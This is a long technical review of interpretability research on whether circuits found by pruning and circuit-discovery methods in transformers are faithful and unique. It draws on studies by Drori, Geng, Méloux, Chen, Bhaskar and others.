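Transformers contain LayerNorm steps, which divide a layer's signals by their scale, a measure of their overall size. Suppose a node contributes 0.5 towards the right answer just before the last LayerNorm, where the scale is 10. After the division, the contribution counts for 0.05. If pruning removes most of the other signals and the scale falls to 1, the same contribution counts for 0.5.

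Pruning can amplify a node's effect so much that one node does what would have taken ten such nodes in the full model. A circuit with only that node could match the full model's output, and a reader might wrongly conclude that one node was enough in the full model too. Zhang limited this amplification in vision transformers, where it had made pruned circuits look slightly smaller.

### Testing circuits from sparse models

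In February 2026, Drori's post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examined the circuits that Gao and colleagues' pruning method finds for three tasks in two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. One transformer was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero.

| Task | Example | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when mia was at the park, she" | The pronoun that fits the name |
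| Two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" | The pronoun that fits the first name |
| Questions | "why do you want that key?" | A question mark or a full stop |

Drori found clearly smaller circuits in sparse models on the two tasks with pronouns. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models improved on the dense one. This is a rough replication of the original result because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

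The circuits could also be interpreted. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends most strongly to the start of the sentence, where the first of the two names appears. Its output suppresses "him" if that name is female. But Drori based this explanation on activations from the pruned model, and had not yet checked whether the same nodes behave this way in the full model.

He first gave the search a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is some evidence of whether the model performs a task. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who saw only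 its size and loss could easily believe that the model performs the nonsense task.

### Missing attention and changed roles

One circuit for the pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name, but in the pruned model it attends equally to every token. The mask replaced all the head's query and key nodes with zeros, so every match score q·k is 0.

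The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In a prompt of seven tokens, equal attention multiplies the name's value by 1/7 and adds almost nothing from the other six tokens. The result is weaker than with focused attention, but it still depends on the name's gender, and a smaller LayerNorm scale could compensate. Drori says the full model could not have used this mechanism. The circuit gives the right pronoun without the step the model uses to find the name.

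He then compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning and gave three examples of nodes that changed.

| Circuit | Node's activity in the pruned model | Node's activity in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names | Shows the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt | Does not depend on the first name there |
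| Questions | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

The change in the first row may be the least serious. In both models the node's value appears higher for male names than for female ones, so pruning may only have shifted its baseline. The other two nodes help choose the answer in the pruned model but can't do so in the same way in the full one. These circuits fail the role check, even though they kept the model's weights. The examples don't show how common such failures are, because Drori doesn't report a count of them across all the nodes.

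Drori also tried a broader measure. He ranked the full model's nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no clear meaning. He suspects they mainly keep signals in their normal range, much as a constant would, so he doesn't treat their absence as proof that a circuit is wrong.

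### Finding a rule that the model does not use

For the two-name task, Drori trained the masks only on prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On such prompts, choosing the pronoun that fits the first name works as well as choosing the one that doesn't fit the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones. The second rule would always be wrong on the same-gender prompts, so the model must mostly use something like the first. The second name may still have a minor influence, since the model scored slightly lower on those prompts.

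Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, with different starting masks and orders of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the second rule. Others behaved more like the model. Which rule a circuit implemented depended on the random start and could not be identified from the loss on the training prompts.

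This resembles the earlier XOR example, where "at least one" and "exactly one" gave the same output on three of the four inputs. A wider set of prompts would expose the wrong rule here too. But Drori's result shows that the search doesn't reliably select the rule the model uses, even when the model's weights contain it.

### What these results depend on

Drori replaced the activations of removed nodes with zeros instead of their means, which Gao and colleagues had used, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. He now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own group's experiments. Because the methods differ, the failures may not be as common in Gao and colleagues' circuits, and Drori's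 preference for small circuits may have made them more common in his.

He also tested whether LayerNorm rescaling was responsible. Pruning had reduced the overall size of the signals entering the last LayerNorm. He then ran the full model on each batch of text, saved its LayerNorm scales, and used them in the pruned model. With the scales frozen, circuits needed many more nodes to reach a given loss, as expected if rescaling had been amplifying small contributions.

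Freezing the scales did not reliably lead the search to the right rule. It improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender prompts in the model from the 100-run experiment but worsened it in a smaller model. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and used the same settings for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run for a given model.

He concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Sparse models could still have smaller faithful circuits. Checking that would require repeating the comparison with a better pruning method.

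### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Drori's circuits were small partly because the search rewarded small size. Geng and colleagues' October 2026 study compared pairs of circuits. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better KL faithfulness agreed less with the model's answers on new prompts. Size can't explain these errors, because both circuits in a pair had the same number of edges, or of heads in one task.

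The four search methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG (a variant of EAP with a different gradient estimate) and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. Each method ran 30 times per task, and each measure used 100 prompts. In the dates task, the second measure counted valid years instead of the model's own answers.

The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from choosing the wrong circuit. The columns show what replaced the removed signals when the researchers calculated the KL score.

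| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

A score unrelated to the second measure would misrank about half the pairs, or somewhat fewer because of ties. KL faithfulness was not much better than that when removed parts were set to zero. It was considerably better with resampling, and the pairs it misranked differed by only one or two points on average. One point is a single prompt out of 100, so many of these pairs were nearly equal.

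Errors were larger when Geng and colleagues built the candidate circuits themselves by swapping some edges in published circuits for others. On the dates task, resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs. Zero ablation misranked 53.4%, and choosing the wrong circuit lost an average of 25.5 points. The circuits and their order on the second measure were the same in both cases, so the replacement values alone had reversed the ranking.

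To test whether context distortion was the cause, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the full model's original signals on edges outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of restored signals that gave the circuit with the better behaviour the better KL faithfulness score, and the same set also worked on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough. Half of the first successful repairs at that level involved 17 edges or fewer.

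This is good evidence that the missing signals contributed to the errors, but the figure of 96 is not a success rate for a single repair. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and a case counted if any set worked. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a diagnostic, not as a new faithfulness score.

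Their standard for better behaviour has a similar weakness, because it also runs the circuits with resampled signals on the removed edges. A circuit could rank higher because it works well with signals from other prompts. Ten circuits with known mechanisms scored between 97% and 100% by this standard, which supports it. But a published circuit for completing Python documentation scored only 34%, so either that circuit is poor or the resampling disturbs it badly. The results show that a circuit can score higher than another yet behave worse under resampling. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the model's actual mechanism.

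### Matching outputs

Drori's search rewarded the pruned model for predicting the required word, regardless of what the full model would have predicted. Edge Pruning trains the pruned model to match the full model's output probabilities. That would rule out the nonsense task, assuming the full model gives the required words little probability. It wouldn't reveal the pair of nodes that contribute +3 and −3, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. It also wouldn't help much with the two pronoun rules if all the prompts had names of opposite gender.

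Matching every output also has a drawback. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method described below, points out that some of a model's behaviour may be noise. A circuit that has to reproduce all of the behaviour must include the sources of that noise. In the earlier example of interference, the model slightly favours "utions" after "IN" for no useful reason. A circuit that matches the model's exact probabilities would have to keep that connection, even though a circuit for a narrow ability might reasonably leave it out.

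### Removing random or adversarial subsets

An ordinary circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once. If those parts don't matter, removing any selection of them should also leave the output unchanged. In the example of cancellation, suppose the proposed circuit contains only the +4 node. Removing neither or both of the other nodes gives the full model's score of 4, but removing only one gives 1 or 7, a difference of 3 in either case.

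Removing both nodes gives an error of 0, so this test misses the problem. Choosing among the four options at random gives an average error of 1.5. An adversarial test uses the worst option, which gives an error of 3. The circuit has to keep all three nodes to pass the adversarial test.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a version of the random test that multiplies each part by a random number between 0 and 1, which gives an average error of 1 in the example. The method was designed for learned parts. Its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. It then searches adversarially, using gradient ascent, for the partial removals of the other pieces that change the model's output most, and trains the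 decomposition to withstand them.

When this method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, an average of about 205 of nearly 10,000 active pieces mattered for a given token. With random partial removals, the loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. The adversarial results depend on how long the search for harmful removals continues.

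| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had found removals that produced a much higher divergence.

It is hard to say how much of this reflects a poor decomposition, because an unrestricted adversary can also break a good one. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add +0.01 or −0.01 to the answer's score, with equal numbers of each. Removing a random half of them typically changes the score by about 0.16, but an adversary can remove all the positive ones and lower it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same removals across a whole batch of text, so it can't exploit the noise in each input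 separately. They also say that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. But there is no agreed point at which to stop the search, and gradient ascent adds computation to every test.

In a comment on Drori's post, someone who works on parameter decomposition recommends the same approach for ordinary circuits. The commenter reports similar failures when pruning graphs of learned pieces, and says that adversarial removal also removes the need to freeze LayerNorm. The LayerNorm claim is plausible, because many of the adversary's choices leave enough other signals in place to keep the scale large, but it would still need testing on the circuits in Drori's post.

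### Causal scrubbing

A mask shows which parts matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests claims about both. A researcher first states what feature of the input each important node represents. Working back from the output, the test then replaces each important node's value with its value on another input that has the same feature. It replaces unimportant nodes' values with their values on any input. If the claim is true, the average performance should not change.

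Suppose the claim about the XOR network from the start of this account is that h₁ represents "at least one", h₂ represents "both", and h₃ doesn't matter. On the input (1, 0), h₁ may take its value from (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), because "at least one" is true for all of them, so it can be 1 or 2. The value of h₂ must come from an input where "both" is false, so it stays at 0, while h₃ can be 1, 2 or 3. The output y = 1 + 3h₁ − 6h₂ − h₃ then lies between 1 and 6, and the answer is still yes. The permitted replacements don't change the answer on the other three inputs either.

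Now suppose we claim that h₂ doesn't matter either. When the test takes h₂ and h₃ together from a random input, the network's average accuracy is only 69%, so the test rejects this false claim.

The first result also shows that the method can accept an inexact description of a node. The node h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, but the test accepts "at least one" because the difference doesn't affect the answers. A test of the exact output would reject this description, since the original output on (1, 0) was 1.

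Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is the result with shuffled labels, the hypotheses scored between 72% and 88%, and the most detailed one scored lowest. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, scored 35%. A version of the account that allowed information to travel along more paths scored 86%.

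The method always replaces a node's value with one it takes on another input. Redwood Research's appendix gives an example of how other replacements can mislead. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to a backup, M3, when M2's output is zero. If M2's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation activate M3, so M2 seems unimportant. Resampling gives M2 a nonzero output that is irrelevant to the current input, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls.

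A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If it leaves out parts that suppress the right answer, replacing their signals may make the model look better than it is. Replacements can also help on some inputs and hurt on others. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives examples in which these gains and losses average out and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Unlike the +3 and −3 nodes, which cancel on a single input, these effects cancel across inputs. Checking the change on each input, or searching for the worst permitted replacement, would expose many such cases.

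The method's main drawback is that the researcher has to state a precise hypothesis before testing it. In a later review, one of its developers said that few people had built on the method, partly because it takes effort to implement and makes explanations look bad. The developer thought the explanations deserved to look bad, and added that the negative results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Drori considers the method a step in the right direction but possibly too strict for the circuits he studied.

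## Different subnetworks that do the same task

Drori repeated one search 100 times and found circuits that had the same low loss but followed different rules. A researcher who runs a search once sees only one of the circuits it could have returned. How much this matters depends on how many other circuits would pass the same tests, which researchers can count in a very small network.

### Every explanation of a small network

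Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every subnetwork with all other nodes and edges deleted, and found 85 that made no mistakes on the validation data.

They then counted the ways to interpret these subnetworks. An interpretation assigns each neuron a threshold, which turns its activation into 0 or 1, and a logic gate that produces this value from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 subnetworks had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

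The unit h₁ in the earlier XOR network shows one source of this ambiguity. It adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The gates of connected neurons must be compatible, which rules out some combinations of thresholds but can leave several.

The total overstates how many different algorithms there are. For one subnetwork of another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations, and many of them differ only in the name of a gate. If one neuron computes "not both" and another computes "neither", combining them with OR gives the same result as the first neuron alone, since "neither" implies "not both". The 24 interpretations reduce to six when they are rewritten as functions of the two original inputs, but six is still too many to call any one of them the network's algorithm.

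They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with the values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, but in the first network they found 159 ways to assign a formula's steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each formula.

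The usual criteria of matching outputs, consistent gates and even a perfect score under interventions did not single out one explanation. Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't resolve the choice either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once lowered the count, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

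To test this on more realistic data, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### Two subnetworks in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small. Their main task was the earlier one of completing a text about two people with the name that occurs only once. They used DiscoGP to learn masks over edges, with zeros in place of removed signals. After finding one subnetwork, they searched again with an extra penalty on reusing its edges:

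overlap penalty = (λ / |E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the earlier subnetwork

l_e is the trainable number that controls edge e, σ(l_e) is approximately the probability of keeping that edge, |E| is the number of edges in the model, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
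| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. This overlap is small, but it is about twice the chance level, even though the search penalised shared edges. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two sets of these sizes drawn uniformly at random would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges, or 1.9% of their union. Random draws would usually give between 33 and 59. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap of A and B as close to that expected by chance.

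Without the penalty, the search favours some edges much more strongly. Two runs that differed only in their random start shared 292 edges, or 18.5% of their union, compared with about 27 edges expected by chance. Across 20 such runs, 20 edges appeared in every subnetwork, compared with 11 when the penalty was used. Twenty random sets of this size would almost never have a single edge in common, although Chen and colleagues take these small numbers as evidence against a common core. The random sets would also cover about 15,000 edges in total, while the 20 unpenalised subnetworks covered 6,560. The runs evidently select different combinations of edges from a limited pool of useful ones.

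The subnetworks also differ more in their edges than in their nodes. A contains 68% of the model's nodes and B contains 73%. Of the nodes that appear in at least one of them, 64% appear in both. On eight other tasks and groupings of tasks, pairs of subnetworks shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, and each subnetwork was right at least 91% of the time.

### Real mechanisms or products of the search

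Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active when it runs normally. They distinguish these from the backup heads that earlier work found in GPT-2, which become important only after the main heads are removed. Alternatively, zero ablation and optimisation may together assemble subnetworks that the intact model doesn't use in this way.

Removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others. B alone is always right, but this larger network scores 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Either B can't work without the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case A and B aren't independent mechanisms, or the other 30,000 edges interfere with B, in which case its perfect score depends on removing most of the model. Running B without the 96 shared edges would help decide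 between these explanations.

This doesn't prove that B is an artefact, since A's and B's edges may all contribute to one widely distributed computation in the intact model. The score of 46.2% is also less informative than it looks, because DiscoGP trains the mask so that the rest of the model fails. But the result is hard to reconcile with two complete mechanisms running side by side, since removing one should leave the other working.

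Other results from the same study suggest that the search itself causes much of the variation. Chen and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with different random starts, and repeated ACDC while changing the order in which it tested the attention heads within a layer.

| Method | Average edges | Edges found in every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
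| Edge Pruning, trained on the model's probabilities | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| ACDC with zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| ACDC with resampling | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |

When Edge Pruning had to match the model's output probabilities, 45% of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 11% when it only had to give the right answer. For ACDC, resampling raised this share from 14% to 49%. Chen and colleagues suspect that matching the probabilities makes circuits more stable by keeping edges that affect the output in general rather than the task specifically. That may be part of the reason, but a circuit is supposed to describe the model, and the runs agree more when the search has less freedom to depart from the model. This supports the view that the search constructs many of the alternative subnetworks rather than finding them in the model, although even in the most stable setting about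 half of an average circuit did not appear in every run.

### A subnetwork of three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected the subnetworks from different runs, searched what remained, and found three edges that matter: with everything else set to zero, the model gives the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output.

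This chain probably works by counting names. It has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head can't attend selectively and should average over the prompt. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once. If the head lowers the score of every name it attends to, the repeated name's score falls more and the right name ends up with the higher score. Drori's pronoun circuit also worked without the attention pattern that its head had in the full model.

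Chen and colleagues gave two reasons why the three edges are not essential, even though removing them from the larger subnetworks reduced average accuracy to 52.3% and new searches without them failed to reach 80%. One is that the full model keeps an accuracy of at least 99.8% when it loses any one of the three, though it falls to about 31% when it loses any two. Cutting one edge already stops a signal that runs along the whole chain, so the damage from a second cut must involve other signals that these edges carry. An accuracy of 31% also means that the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one, so the damage goes beyond losing one way to find the answer.

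The other reason is that searches without the three edges do succeed when the prompts are divided into two groups by the order of the names. But this changes the task, because the right answer is always the first name in the prompt for one group and the second for the other. A subnetwork can then succeed by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated, so this success doesn't show that the model has another way to perform the original task.

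### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect large models to contain many circuits for the same task. Their argument resembles the earlier one about subset sums.

1. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on each prompt. A subnetwork's output then depends on the sum over the edges it keeps.
2. Round these sums to a precision of δ. If there are more possible subnetworks than rounded results, at least two subnetworks must have nearly the same outputs.
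3. If enough subnetworks share one rounded result, some pair of them must have few edges in common.
4. If a subnetwork's scores for all possible answers are close enough to the model's, it gives the same answers. For example, when the model's top answer leads by 2, changing every score by less than 1 can't alter which answer wins.

Steps 2 and 3 show that two subnetworks agree with each other, but the proof separately assumes that they agree with the model. Step 1 is also doubtful here, because it treats removing edges as a small change, while A and B leave out 96% of them.

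There may also be too few possible masks for the counting argument to work. The proof uses a coarser graph with one edge for each attention head and MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 Small 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, possible masks. If the output on each prompt could take only three distinguishable values, 100 prompts would allow 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, combinations. That is more than the number of masks, so the argument wouldn't guarantee that two masks give the same outputs, though different circuits for the same task may still exist. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

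### Agreement on familiar data only

Having different circuits for the same task matters more if they behave differently on some inputs, and Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found in *The Heuristic Core* that they may. They finetuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, froze its weights, and learned masks over whole attention heads and MLP layers. They trained the masks to match the full model's output probabilities and replaced the outputs of removed parts with their mean values. These choices give the search less freedom than it would have if it masked individual edges and only had to produce the right answer.

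Twelve searches with different random seeds each removed half of these parts. On familiar data, the resulting subnetworks all came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs designed to defeat the common shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever they share many words. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran". On "if" sentences like this, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that did best on them got only 19.5% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Another got 41.4% on the swapped pairs but 18.0% on the "if" sentences.

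Nine attention heads appeared in all the subnetworks, and also in 12 sparser ones that kept only 30% of the parts and relied almost entirely on shortcuts. Twelve random selections at that sparsity would share 0.00008 heads on average. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, which fits the shortcut. Every subnetwork also kept all the MLP layers.

Removing the nine heads from the full model sharply reduced its accuracy on the difficult sentences, which suggests that they are not a shortcut circuit competing with a better one. This differs from Merrill and colleagues' study of grokking, in which dense and sparse subnetworks did compete. The nine heads were already present before the model learned to handle the difficult sentences, and as it learned, it took larger subnetworks to match its performance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model builds on the simple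 heads by adding others that use their output. A stable core can therefore be a necessary part of a mechanism and still give the wrong impression of what the whole model does.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuits can also vary when the data change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of this variation to the scoring method. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from one prompt to another, and scores a signal by multiplying its total change by the average gradient along the way. Suppose a signal changes by 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1, so EAP-IG gives the signal a score of 1. A new method, CEAP, multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point and gives a score of 2, which is the signal's actual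 effect. Across new samples of the same kind of prompt, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

Some of the variation also comes from how they measure faithfulness on single prompts. They divide the circuit's effect on the output by the model's effect and record the distance from 1. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, the gap is still 0.2, but the error is only 0.25. Most of the extreme scores they observed came from prompts where the model's effect was close to zero, so a very bad score on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

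Differences between circuits are harder to dismiss when they follow changes in wording. Circuits for individual prompts in which GPT-2 Small chose between singular and plural verbs fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for such a task because people can phrase it in endless ways. They also tested Gao and colleagues' sparse models. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the increase doesn't show that the model had merged its methods for a single task.

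The experiments on GPT-2 with a single task show that low overlap isn't enough to conclude that two circuits work differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares behaviour instead, by scoring each circuit on the other variant for 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits stayed faithful on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so counting shared edges would not have distinguished the two groups.

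A single faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In the same study, a search on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which box holds which object returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. Circuits found on one task alone scored close to zero or below on the other. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the boxes circuit. The researchers mixed these tasks deliberately, but in an ordinary dataset, a good average score would not reveal such a mixture.

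### Claims that survive several answers

Repeating a search with new random starts, samples and wordings can support a claim about the parts that keep recurring, provided they recur more often than chance predicts, as the nine heads in BERT do. The role of these heads still needs a separate check in the full model, since a part may recur only because almost every computation passes through it.

For the parts that vary, a researcher can report several candidate circuits and look for inputs or interventions on which they disagree. Running the full model in those cases can rule out some candidates, as it did with Drori's prompts containing two names of the same gender. Candidates that always agree may differ only in description, like many of the 24 interpretations of the XOR subnetwork. Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations needn't be unique if they are meant to predict or control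 a model. For finding out how a model works, they suggest stricter criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the model's internal states and justify every omission.

A narrower causal claim doesn't require a unique circuit. One can claim that a particular set of edges is enough to produce the output on stated prompts, with stated replacements for the missing signals. This remains true if another set is also enough, but it can't safely be extended to new prompts. In one example, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, so that the model determines its limits rather than human judgment, but nobody yet has a principled way to identify those prompts.
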